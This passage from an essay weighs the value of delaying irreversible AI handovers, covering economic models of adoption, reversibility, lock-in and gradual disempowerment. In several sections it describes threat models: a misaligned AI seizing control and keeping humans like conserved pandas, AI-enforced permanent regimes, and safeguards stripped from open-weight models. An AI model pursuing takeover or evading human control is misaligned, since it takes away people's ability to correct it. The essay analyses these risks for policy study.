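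The second condition is the doubtful one. Forethought argues that the correct moral view, if there is one, would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. Philosophers disagree about whether believing something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to find out what morality requires. If it does not, they may find out and carry on as before, like people who agree they ought to give more to charity but don't. A realist can therefore be sure there is something to learn but doubt that learning it would change what later decision-makers do.

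Anti-realists deny that there are independent truths about value, so they need some other standard for improvement. In the simplest version of anti-realism, one outcome is better than another for a person if that person now prefers it. On this view, people can still be wrong about facts, but any change in their basic preferences is drift rather than improvement, and they have no reason to preserve options for successors who want different things.

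A more careful version appeals to what a person would want after reflecting under good conditions, knowing the facts and having resolved their contradictions. On this version, people can be mistaken about their own values, so they have a reason to keep options open while they think. But this is a reason to trust a particular kind of reflection, which society may never carry out. People may also reach different conclusions when they reflect. Forethought compares this to two people who start walking from the same spot. After ten metres in any direction they are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, and wanted as much happiness as possible, they could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of minds to create.

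People reflecting on their values have to choose how to do it, including how much weight to give simple principles when they clash with strong intuitions. The order in which they meet the arguments may also affect their conclusions. Asking them afterwards whether they approve of the process tells us little, because people who had been successfully brainwashed would approve too. Very capable AI advisers could correct factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning, which may cause a good deal of moral disagreement. But Forethought points out that politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people might use AI advisers in the same way.

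In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues for deciding later in a way that makes some allowance for these problems. He proposes aiming for a halfway stage from which society could steer itself towards an excellent future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. His provisional list of what this would take includes preserving options, cultivating people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, and organising collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time. In the example above, measures like the last two would raise q, while preserving options alone would not change it.

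### Certainty about one definition

Kreps's formula gives no option value to somebody who is certain that permanent disempowerment is the catastrophe and that no argument could show otherwise. With a probability of 1 on that view, self-rule alone is worth 100 and the other futures add nothing. At 98% for that view and 1% for each of the others, self-rule alone is worth 99.2 and the full menu 100, so the other futures add only 0.8. If this person also expects drift, they have a strong reason to lock in self-rule while they can.

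They may still want a reserve. Barberà and Grodal (2011), in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*, model an agent with a single fixed utility function who must draw up a shortlist now and choose from it later. The agent can prefer a longer shortlist even if its best item is the same, and one obvious reason is that the best item may no longer be available by the time of the choice. Suppose self-rule has a 20% chance of proving impossible, which would leave nothing of value if people had kept no alternative. Keeping expansion in reserve then adds 0.2 × 30 = 6. Guardianship adds nothing, because this person gives it a score of 0. The argument is therefore a reason to preserve other people's preferred futures only if this person finds them tolerable as second choices.

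Bargaining gives people who are confident in their own definition of catastrophe another reason to keep options open. Others will be just as confident in different definitions, and nobody can be sure of winning. Forethought describes a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other accessible galaxies, both get a future very close to the best they could hope for. Each side keeps a future open for the other in return for something it wants, and neither has to doubt its own values. But a person who finds permanent AI rule intolerable anywhere could not accept it in distant galaxies in exchange for self-rule at home.

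### Rules for people who may change their minds

A recent argument in social contract theory, the study of what rules people with different values could all accept, applies Kreps's work to institutions. In one older approach, people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy in society, but their reason to accept the rules weakens once they find out. The newer argument relies on people's uncertainty about what they will come to care about, which usually lasts longer.

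Its basic case is a shared dinner. Alf wants meat tomorrow and Betty wants fish, so if both were sure of their tastes, they would book different restaurants. If each might change their mind, both may prefer a restaurant that serves meat and fish, even at a higher price. Let p be the probability that a person's taste will change, γ what they would lose by being stuck with the old choice, and k the extra cost of the broader menu. The broader menu is better for that person if pγ > k. With a 20% chance of a change and a loss of 50, the broader menu is worth up to 10 extra.

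The same reasoning applies to residents who want to protect a neighbourhood and campaigners who want more housing. The residents may one day want affordable homes for their children, and the campaigners may come to value quiet streets. Both could accept permission for denser building that expires on a set date unless a review renews it. Finished buildings would stay, but permission to build more could still be withdrawn.

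This approach aims to preserve only those futures that a person can recognise under some value they already hold and could realistically come to live. For example, someone with no wish for children can still understand parenthood as a form of love. The test excludes the most alien kinds of value drift, but it doesn't distinguish learning from drift within familiar values. A person may slide from loyalty into fanaticism and recognise loyalty at every stage. Because many future options are still unknown, the argument also supports rules that let new ones appear, such as freedom of inquiry, and that admit them provisionally, with review dates and clear ways out.

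The argument has two limits when applied to AI. It appeals to prudence, meaning people's concern for their own future selves, but many of the people who live with a handover will not have been born when it happens. Concern for children, and for projects that need successors, extends the argument to some of them, but not reliably to all. The agreement also depends on being able to end a trial with limited losses. A five-year trial of AI systems in a tax office, with staff ready to take over again, might meet that condition, but a permanent handover could not.

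## Whether waiting or use teaches more

A trial of AI systems in a tax office would limit losses, and people would also learn from it, perhaps about the errors the systems make or how quickly the staff could take over again. They would learn neither by waiting five years without a trial. Quasi-option value therefore depends on where information comes from, and economists who study AI make different assumptions about that. People can learn about the dangers by waiting if these become clear with time, but not if they show up only when people use the technology.

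### Learning that comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, such as disinformation that harms democracy or a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks. If the disaster strikes, every sector that has switched suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

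In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Society does best by letting the least dangerous sectors switch first and the most dangerous ones last. The best path is gradual and typically convex: adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years.

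If it grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60. One might expect a better technology to justify faster adoption, but the rule for switching shows why it may not. A sector should switch when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where αN is the sector's output with the new technology and O is its output with the old one. The right side is the expected loss. μ is the believed probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck with the new technology. The terms in brackets are the losses from being stuck, which are the old technology's lost output and the amount by which the damage, δN, exceeds the new technology's output. These losses continue forever, so the formula divides each by the discount rate ρ minus the growth rate of the corresponding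 technology, g_O for the old and g_N for the new.

Faster growth increases this loss in two ways. The damage grows as the technology becomes more capable, and the distant future matters more, so the loss from a short delay is small compared with a permanent loss. At the example's discount rate of 4%, each unit of yearly net damage counts as about 71 units in total if the technology grows by 2.6%, and as 500 if it grows by 3.8%. The extra 20 years therefore depend heavily on how close 3.8% is to 4%.

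These results also depend on damage growing with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) hold damage constant in their *Online Appendix*, faster growth calls for faster adoption. They argue that many of the expected dangers of AI do grow with capability, which is plausible for disinformation and loss of control.

### Learning that comes from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same rate however many sectors have switched to the new technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and instead assumes that people learn through use. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the rate of adoption, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses the technology. The two results differ because of this assumption.

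An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether waiting or use teaches more. There are two equally important periods. Using AI throughout the economy brings benefits of 10 per period, but there is a 35% chance that it also does harm of 30 per period. The expected value is −0.5 per period, so people who could learn nothing would not adopt it. In the middle column below, waiting one period reveals any harm. In the right-hand column, full use reveals it for certain, and adopting AI in 46% of the economy has a 46% chance of revealing it.

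| First-period choice | Total value if time reveals the harm | Total value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6.5 | 0 |
| Adopt fully, able to withdraw | 6 | 6 |
| Adopt fully, unable to withdraw | −1 | −1 |
| Adopt in 46% of the economy, unable to withdraw | 3 | 1 |

If time reveals the harm, waiting is best, because people adopt in the second period only if AI is harmless. If only use reveals it, people who wait learn nothing and still don't adopt in the second period. If they can withdraw, they do better to adopt fully at once, because they expect to lose 0.5 in the first period and gain 6.5 in the second. If they cannot withdraw, full adoption is the worst choice in the table, but adopting in part of the economy is still slightly better than waiting.

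Gans finds the same pattern more generally. When people learn through use and can reverse adoption, the prospect of learning always favours adopting faster. When they cannot reverse it, that prospect makes optimists more cautious but may lead pessimists to adopt a little to find out more. The case for speed is therefore strongest for deployments that people can undo.

The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans expects lab learning to work when a product behaves the same way in tests as in the world, as drugs and building materials more or less do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Laboratory tests can show that a chatbot writes passable essays, but it may take years of use in schools to show whether pupils stop trying or learn more from personal tuition.

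Waiting is also of little use if nobody does the research. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, argues that a pause in AI is justified by what people learn during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI developer that risks an irreversible loss of human control. If safety research achieves nothing, pausing only prolongs the danger from the systems already running. In Gan's main scenario, which relies on forecasters' judgements rather than measurements, a year of extra safety research at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

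But Gan considers a case in which stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early on goes out of date. In that case, the best time to pause is about nine months into an 18-month development period, which cuts the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once. Even researchers who need time may learn more once they have a stronger system to study.

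### Small pilots and speed limits

People can also use a technology on a small scale before committing to it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a September 2026 model by Gaurav Tewari of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, describes a firm that can install AI throughout its business now, run a small pilot, or wait. The firm doesn't know how good the next generation of models will be. In the model, if this uncertainty grows but the average forecast stays the same, waiting and piloting both become more valuable, because the firm can still decline full deployment if the new models disappoint. The value of immediate full deployment doesn't change, because the firm is already committed and the good and bad surprises cancel out.

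A pilot is better for a firm than waiting only if the lessons are worth more than the pilot costs and remain useful when the model changes. In one illustrative case, where full deployment would capture only a fifth of later improvements, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If full deployment could capture four-fifths, it would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice. These figures count only the firm's profits, not harm to others.

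Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, do include harm to others, and recommend a similar approach. A regulator either permits a release or first requires a test on a limited group of users before deciding whether to allow a wider release. They give the example of Anthropic, which in April 2026 released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group to learn about its risks. In the paper's model, such tests are valuable when uncertainty is high and the developer can still withdraw the system.

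*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning through both time and use, and assumes that nobody can scale the technology back. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a firm may scale up in each period and which the regulator adjusts as news arrives. This policy gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know how firms learn or how much risk they like to take. The model also allows for side effects that become visible only after the technology has been in use for some time. Neither a long pause nor a sudden rollout would reveal those effects in time to limit them.

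### What could show which definition is right

All these economic models concern measurable harms. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in units of output, and Gans subtracts it from the benefits. Gans's model comes closest to addressing existential catastrophe, but he assumes that losing control is the catastrophe. None of the models addresses how to find out whether something that has happened is bad.

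One fact that would help is whether AI systems are conscious. In the earlier example of three futures, expansion scored 100 on the curtailed-potential view because the digital minds were happy. If they felt nothing, it might score 10. Self-rule would then be the best future on that view too, and keeping all three futures open would be worth only 6 more than self-rule alone, instead of 24. Research on consciousness needs time and some AI systems to study, but not a handover. Mass use would probably add little, since a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

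Researchers may never know for certain whether a machine feels anything, because they have no independent way to check. Even if they did know, that would not settle which definition of catastrophe is right. Someone who values human control for its own sake could accept that the AIs were happy and still regard permanent AI rule as a catastrophe.

Finding out whether people could regain control after losing it requires using AI in trials where they practise taking control back. It also takes time, because some obstacles appear slowly. For example, tax inspectors replaced by AI could return to work after five years, but after thirty most would have retired.

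Small trials are weak evidence about a full handover, however, because people outside the tax office still control the courts, the police and the electricity supply. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that a full handover would be impossible to reverse. A small trial has a 95% chance of ending with people back in control if the full handover would be irreversible, and a 99% chance if it would be reversible. A successful trial should then lower the 30% only to about 29%, while a failed one should raise it to about 68%. Such trials are worth running mainly for the small chance that they fail. Only a full handover would properly test whether it can be reversed, and if the result was bad, nobody could act on it. Gans's argument for learning through use does not support running that experiment.

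Limited handovers could also show people what it is like to live with less control. A city might let an AI system set its budget for five years, then return the job to the elected council and ask residents which arrangement they preferred. Their answers would draw on experience that people cannot get by waiting or by reading about AI government.

But the residents would have known that the council was coming back, so they would not have experienced a permanent loss of control. Their values might also have drifted as they got used to the arrangement. Researchers could reduce that problem by asking residents beforehand what they would regard as a serious loss, and by comparing them with people in a similar city that kept its council. Even then, people who accepted the survey results could still disagree about whether the residents had learned something or their values had drifted.

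That disagreement is about values, so only moral argument could resolve it. Argument requires delay and people who work on the question and are free to disagree, but it doesn't require deploying AI. It can make progress by exposing consequences that people had not noticed. For example, people who fear disempowerment have to answer the point that the median person has almost no influence today. But their answer may satisfy only them, and the dispute may never end.

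In the original handover example, waiting had a quasi-option value of 40 for people who were certain to learn the answer by doing so. If there is only a one-in-five chance that argument will settle the matter while they wait, and they otherwise learn nothing, that value falls to 8. They should then wait only if they lose less than 8 by delaying.

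## What makes a step in AI development irreversible

The handover calculations assumed either that nobody could undo the step or that everybody knew what undoing it would cost. A real government wouldn't be sure of either. If it let AI systems run its tax offices, it could probably take the work back, but it couldn't say beforehand how long that would take, what it would cost, or whether anyone would still want to try.

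"Irreversible" is useless as a warning if taken literally, because it applies to everything. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that time runs only one way, so someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working can never get that afternoon back. Yet people can often restore developed land, and even lost forests, if they spend enough money. Sunstein therefore suggests asking how much it would cost to reverse an effect, rather than whether it can be reversed at all.

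### A working definition

With AI, cost is only part of the problem, because an attempt to reverse a step may fail, or may succeed too late to help anyone now alive. A more useful definition is that a step is irreversible for a group of people to the extent that they are unlikely to regain their earlier options within a given time and at a cost they can bear. Reversibility is then a probability:

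R = P(the group regains its earlier options within T years at a cost of at most K)

A step with R close to 1 is reversible, and one with R close to 0 is irreversible. The definition mentions a group because one step can give some people more options while removing everyone else's. As MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a world dictator might later give up power, so many futures could in principle remain possible, although only the dictator could choose among them.

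Reversal can fail for physical reasons (the tax inspectors have died and nobody else knows the work), for political reasons (whoever holds power would stop the attempt) or for motivational ones (nobody is left who wants to try). So R is the product of three probabilities:

R = P(possible) × P(permitted, if possible) × P(wanted, if possible and permitted)

Suppose each is 0.9, so R is about 0.73. In the handover example, there was a 40% chance of learning that losing control is a catastrophe. If taking control back costs 25 and failing to do so costs 100, handing over now is worth 60 − 0.4 × (0.73 × 25 + 0.27 × 100), or about 42. Waiting is better if the delay costs less than about 18, whereas the threshold was 10 when reversal was certain to succeed. Now suppose people have grown so used to AI rule that they would act on the bad news only one time in ten. R falls to 0.08 and the threshold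 rises to about 38, almost the same as the 40 for a permanent handover, although the physical and political barriers are as low as before.

The motivational barrier is easy to overlook because it looks like contentment or work in progress. US law requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before committing to it. Sunstein describes an opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, favoured sometimes halting projects that began without a proper study. Breyer reasoned that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have just started. They keep the authority to stop, but become less inclined to use it as the work proceeds.

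*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models how organisations divide work between people and machines. In the model, once an AI system does a job more cheaply than a person, allowing for risk, the cheapest arrangement never gives the job back to that person as long as human costs stay the same. The organisation could reverse the step at any time, because the model assumes that switching costs almost nothing, but it would have no reason to do so unless workers became more skilled, a new regulation took effect or the risk from AI rose.

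People may leave a step in place because it was a good one, so the last probability in the formula should be an estimate of what they would want if the step had gone wrong.

### Losses that nothing can make good

A change can be permanent without mattering much. Sunstein's example is the loss of a wisdom tooth, which few people miss. He thinks environmentalists who worry about irreversible harm have two different things in mind. One is lost flexibility, which is the subject of option value. The other is the loss of something unique, such as a species of tiger, for which no amount of money is a substitute. People will pay only so much to save tigers, so their value isn't infinite, but paying those who cared about the tigers does not replace what they lost. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if whatever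 can be done is not enough. He adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough.

People can agree that R is zero in the comfortable future under AI rule, even though the loss is greater for some than for others. Everybody in that future receives comfort in return for self-government, much as a tax inspector who loses a job to AI might receive a generous pension and regard it as full compensation. People who valued self-government mainly because it kept them safe and prosperous have lost little, but comfort cannot replace what is lost to those who valued it for its own sake.

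Losing options and losing something irreplaceable matter for different reasons. Keeping options open makes sense only if we expect to learn something that could change our choice. Protecting something irreplaceable makes sense even if we expect to learn nothing, provided we already think it valuable. Someone who doubts that moral argument will ever settle how bad disempowerment would be can still oppose a handover in order to protect something irreplaceable, but they are then making an ordinary value judgement.

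People also give up flexibility on purpose. Sunstein mentions Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, and constitutions, which bind later majorities. A low R is therefore a reason to examine a step more closely, though people sometimes take a step because its R is low.

### Where the point of no return lies

The point of no return for extinction comes when it is too late to save enough people for humanity to recover. This could be long before the last death, for instance once a lethal engineered virus has spread everywhere.

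If humans went extinct, another civilisation might eventually replace ours. MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that, if most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that our region would stay empty. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75% less to the very long-term future than if nothing would replace us. Extinction would still be just as bad for the people who die, and for anyone who cares about humanity in particular.

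Permanent disempowerment begins when people could no longer take back control, even if they tried. They may not notice until an attempt fails years later, because elections could go on as usual. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines a misaligned AI that takes over and conserves *Homo sapiens* as humans have conserved giant pandas. In that scenario, humans would survive but have no say in whether they continued to.

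The point of no return is hardest to identify for curtailed potential, because it depends on what a good future needs. Humans could pass it while fully in charge, for example by dividing up the galaxies in a way nobody can later change. Some permanent losses are also too small to count as catastrophes. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would cut the chance of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable for all time. If a future without that government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95, so someone who looked only for catastrophes would wrongly accept it.

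### How a regime could become permanent

Until now, regimes have ended because rulers died, soldiers disobeyed, children rejected their parents' ideas, neighbours invaded, or an invention or a bad harvest disrupted everyone's plans. MacAskill's essay describes how advanced technology could remove each of these causes.

AI could first remove the chance that police and soldiers will disobey. A dominant power that wanted to make a constitution permanent could train an AI system to understand it and to have enforcing it as a goal, then give that system control of the police and the army. It could keep copies in many places in case one was destroyed, and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant. Two rival countries could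 bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify the other's AI systems, and both might want to, since it could prevent a war between them.

Death and succession could also stop bringing change, because digital minds do not age and medicine might stop people from ageing. MacAskill asks us to imagine that Stalin had been able to copy his own mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Even a ruler who died could choose what came next, because most new minds would probably be AIs whose preferences somebody had designed. A dictator whose subjects were built to be loyal would not need to spy on them. This is the most complete form of the motivational barrier, and it does not require a dictator. If moral progress depends partly on young people growing up without their elders' views, well-meaning parents who could choose their children's values might end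 it. People might also alter their own minds, for example to make their religious faith immune to evidence.

Outside shocks could also become less of a threat. A single world power would have no foreign enemies. Several powers could also hold their positions indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack, which is plausible between stars because the distances are enormous. Whoever settled a star system first might then keep it forever. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. The richest or most powerful people when this expansion began could end up owning nearly everything. A civilisation that had already invented almost everything would also face few surprises from new technology, and better forecasting would protect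 it from floods, epidemics and its own mistakes.

AI systems that seized control could use most of these methods. They would probably then build their own civilisation, so MacAskill argues that a takeover is bad in the long run only if that civilisation would be worse than ours. Someone who thinks disempowerment is itself the catastrophe would consider the takeover catastrophic whatever civilisation followed.

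MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, that is, in how widely possible futures differ in value. He attributes most of this reduction to events other than extinction or AI takeover.

He also finds "lock-in" surprisingly hard to define. Defining it as a state that nobody can leave would exclude rulers who could change society but never choose to, which he regards as a central case. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, where Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could preserve institutions indefinitely. They consider a feature of the world locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. Society can still change after that. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but in ways that depended on which country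 had won.

Their definition and R usually agree, since a society that cannot regain its options has fewer possible futures. They differ when everyone sees a loss coming. If it had been obvious for decades that AI systems would end up in control, there would be little uncertainty left to remove, and so no moment of lock-in under their definition, but people would still have lost control for good. R is the better guide for deciding whether to take a step because it measures what the step takes away.

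### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could become permanent even if it lacks the technology for permanent rule when it takes power. For example, a world government that can keep itself in office for ten years may use that time to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity, by analogy with a rocket moving fast enough never to fall back.

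Whether the regime can last forever depends on how its risk of failure changes over time. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, which lasts ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime has about a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and it is certain to fall eventually. If the risk halves each period, it has about an 81% chance of never falling. The point of no return can therefore come early, while the regime still looks fragile and its opponents are waiting for the next election.

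People could use the same process for better ends. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a society might use a short period of collective reflection to arrange a longer one. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have done something similar, if the United States builds superintelligent AI first and the institutions that follow enforce liberal ideas from the US Constitution.

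### Options lost with no single decision

In the economists' models, somebody decides whether to take the irreversible step. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control without anyone making such a decision. Companies and ministries separately choose to use AI, usually for good reasons, and those that refuse fall behind competitors that use it.

Suppose a country switches its hundred tax offices to AI one at a time. The first switch is easy to reverse because the other ninety-nine offices can lend staff, but after the last switch no office has staff left to lend. Each office might correctly have judged its own switch easy to reverse at the time, so a rule applied to each step separately would have allowed them all. R for the country as a whole could still end up close to zero.

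All three barriers rise as AI takes over more work. People often stop training for a job before AI takes it over, because they expect that it will, so the skills needed for a reversal disappear early. The political barrier rises as the state stops needing people's work. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and even dictators have needed human police officers, who can refuse an order. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies and polices its streets with machines has less reason to listen to its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* points to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments already depend less on their citizens and citizens are less engaged in politics. The economy may also be booming and entertainment may be better than ever, which gives people little reason to want their influence back.

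Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. If people lose their wages, the state can support them with money from AI profits, but then they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. The paper therefore calls the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible", although no law of nature would prevent people from regaining it.

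### Reasons to doubt permanence

Sceptics reply that nothing in history has lasted, including empires, religions and ideologies, so the effects of whatever people do this century should eventually fade too. MacAskill answers that past change doesn't rule out future permanence, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles into a slot.

His evidence that rulers will try to make their power permanent is a list of purges, but it includes attempts that failed. Mary I had English Protestants burned at the stake, but within a few years she was dead and Elizabeth I had outlawed the Catholic Mass. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia, and a Vietnamese invasion drove them out in 1979. These attempts failed because of death, succession and foreign armies, obstacles that the new technologies might remove. The historical record is therefore good evidence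 of what rulers want, but it doesn't tell us much about how long an AI-enforced regime would last.

But the technologies do not exist yet, and the case for them is still mostly an outline. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, admitted on the blog Cold Takes that his main discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". An AI-enforced constitution would need an AI whose goals stayed fixed through centuries of unforeseen events. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a few decades while people still did half the work, they might have time to notice what they were losing and organise to keep it.

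How much these doubts matter depends on T, the time allowed for reversal. Suppose that an AI-backed dictatorship has a 10% chance of collapsing in any century. It would last 1,000 years on average and would almost certainly be gone in 100,000. Someone concerned with the next billion years could regard it as temporary, provided it did no lasting damage. For everybody alive when it began, and for their grandchildren, it would be effectively irreversible. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger against claims about curtailed potential than against the fear of losing control within our own lifetimes.

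### Open-weight models

Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such releases irreversible because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. It also credits them with helping research and innovation. Users can modify the models freely, which makes the models useful but also makes the safeguards easier to remove.

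Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or fix a dangerous flaw in every copy. Governments can still prepare for misuse, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, since prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access may undermine safety, says that watermarks can link AI-generated content to its source but cannot prevent misuse, and that skilled attackers often get around such defences. Publishing the weights also spreads power, because a government cannot take the model away from its opponents. An irreversible release might therefore make it slightly harder for a government to lock in its power.

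Adopting a released model is easier to reverse than releasing it. On November 20, 2026, the chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

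According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the warning was that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But in their foreword, the chairs apply those figures to the earlier technologies, whose pattern they fear AI will repeat, and say that replacing adapted versions of a model "can take months of work". Both estimates could be right. A company that knows which model it uses might replace it in months, while a whole country could need years, because other firms may have adapted the model, renamed it and built it into products that don't disclose its origin.

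The models are cheap and work well, so companies have little reason to remove them until someone forces them to. Even if every American company switched tomorrow, the weights would still be on computers all over the world, and the chairs estimate that anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power could strip out the safeguards.

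## Whether later decision-makers would use the option well

Preserving an option helps only if somebody later uses it well. The handover example assumed this, but real successors might misread the evidence, ignore it or want something else. Several writers argue that these failures are most likely in the futures that most need correcting.

### Who controls a bad future

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, examine the option of not settling space. Settlement could multiply happiness, but it could also multiply suffering, for instance if settlers took wild animals with them or built sentient machines. If humanity survives, our descendants can study whether settling space would be good and decide against it if they find it would be bad.

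Leaving the decision to our descendants makes sense only if they would decide better than we would. For that, they would need better values, a better understanding of what settling space would be like, or more willingness and ability to act on moral reasons. Improving in one of these ways might not be enough, because to stay home they would have to reach a fairly high standard in all three. Descendants who knew that settlement would be terrible might still go because it was profitable, and if nearly everyone agreed to stay, a single group with a spacecraft could break the agreement. Small moral improvements may therefore add nothing to the value of the option.

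As Rozendal also argued, people who did reach that standard would rarely need the option, since they would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the potential harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, who would make worse decisions than we would today. They illustrate this with invented scores for settling space. On a disvalue-focused view, preventing bad things matters far more than creating good ones, while a balanced view values both.

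| Correct moral view | Indifferent actors in control | Good actors in control |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, settling space is worth −3.75 on average. Good actors who discover that the disvalue-focused view is correct will stay at home, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average by 2.5. Preventing settlement in all three bad cases would instead raise it by 28.75. The option leaves the −100 unchanged because the indifferent actors don't want to use it.

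Brauner and Grosse-Holz also built a model in which the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units. The option value was 0.07. That is roughly a third of the maximum, since an option that people always used correctly would be worth about 0.22 if the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero. They call the effect "probably fairly moderate" and stress that it depends on one's moral and factual views. The option value is larger for somebody who trusts future people but doesn't know which moral view is right, because future people may find out, and close to zero for somebody whose main worry is that future people will not care.

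Lukas Gloor, in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, reaches a similar conclusion for people who mainly want to prevent bad outcomes. Gloor calls their views downside-focused, and views that put more weight on creating very good futures upside-focused. If 99% of individuals in a vast civilisation flourished and 1% suffered terribly, an upside-focused person might consider it a triumph and a downside-focused person a disaster.

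Some people argue that even those with downside-focused views should prioritize preventing extinction, since our descendants can adopt such a view later if it proves correct. Gloor replies that people would then act on the view only when it is least needed, because if careful and modest altruists control the future, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from accidents, in which events pass a point of no return and compassionate people lose control.

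People could cause such an accident without being cruel. Developers might give a powerful AI a definition of suffering that leaves out minds they would have cared about on reflection, such as insect-like digital minds or the characters in a sophisticated virtual world. An AI with random goals would also ignore those minds, but people who value conscious life are more likely than such an AI to create them. A civilisation whose values were nearly right could therefore do harm that an indifferent one would not.

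In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni applies the criticism to s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Such suffering is most likely where ordinary human values no longer control events, which could happen without human extinction. Settlers might spread to distant stars before humanity had thought carefully about its values, and would then be too far apart to coordinate. AI systems that permanently disempowered humans might also cause enormous suffering. DiGiovanni concludes that option value does not necessarily favour working on extinction from AI over working on s-risks directly.

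The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* collects these passages and asks why a dystopia would be so dystopian if its inhabitants were able and willing to reflect together and end it. The post recommends putting some effort now into preventing the worst futures, because we cannot count on later people to do it. It does not recommend letting humanity die out.

### How much trust waiting requires

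Adding untrustworthy successors to the handover example shows how good they would have to be. Here q is the probability that they will choose correctly whatever the answer turns out to be, and r is what the outcome is worth if they don't. Handing over now is still worth 20, so waiting is better if

60q + (1 − q)r − c > 20

The result depends heavily on what the successors do when they fail.

| What successors do if they do not choose correctly | r | q must exceed, if c is 0 | q must exceed, if c is 10 |
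|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over whatever they learn | 20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Keep control whatever they learn | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
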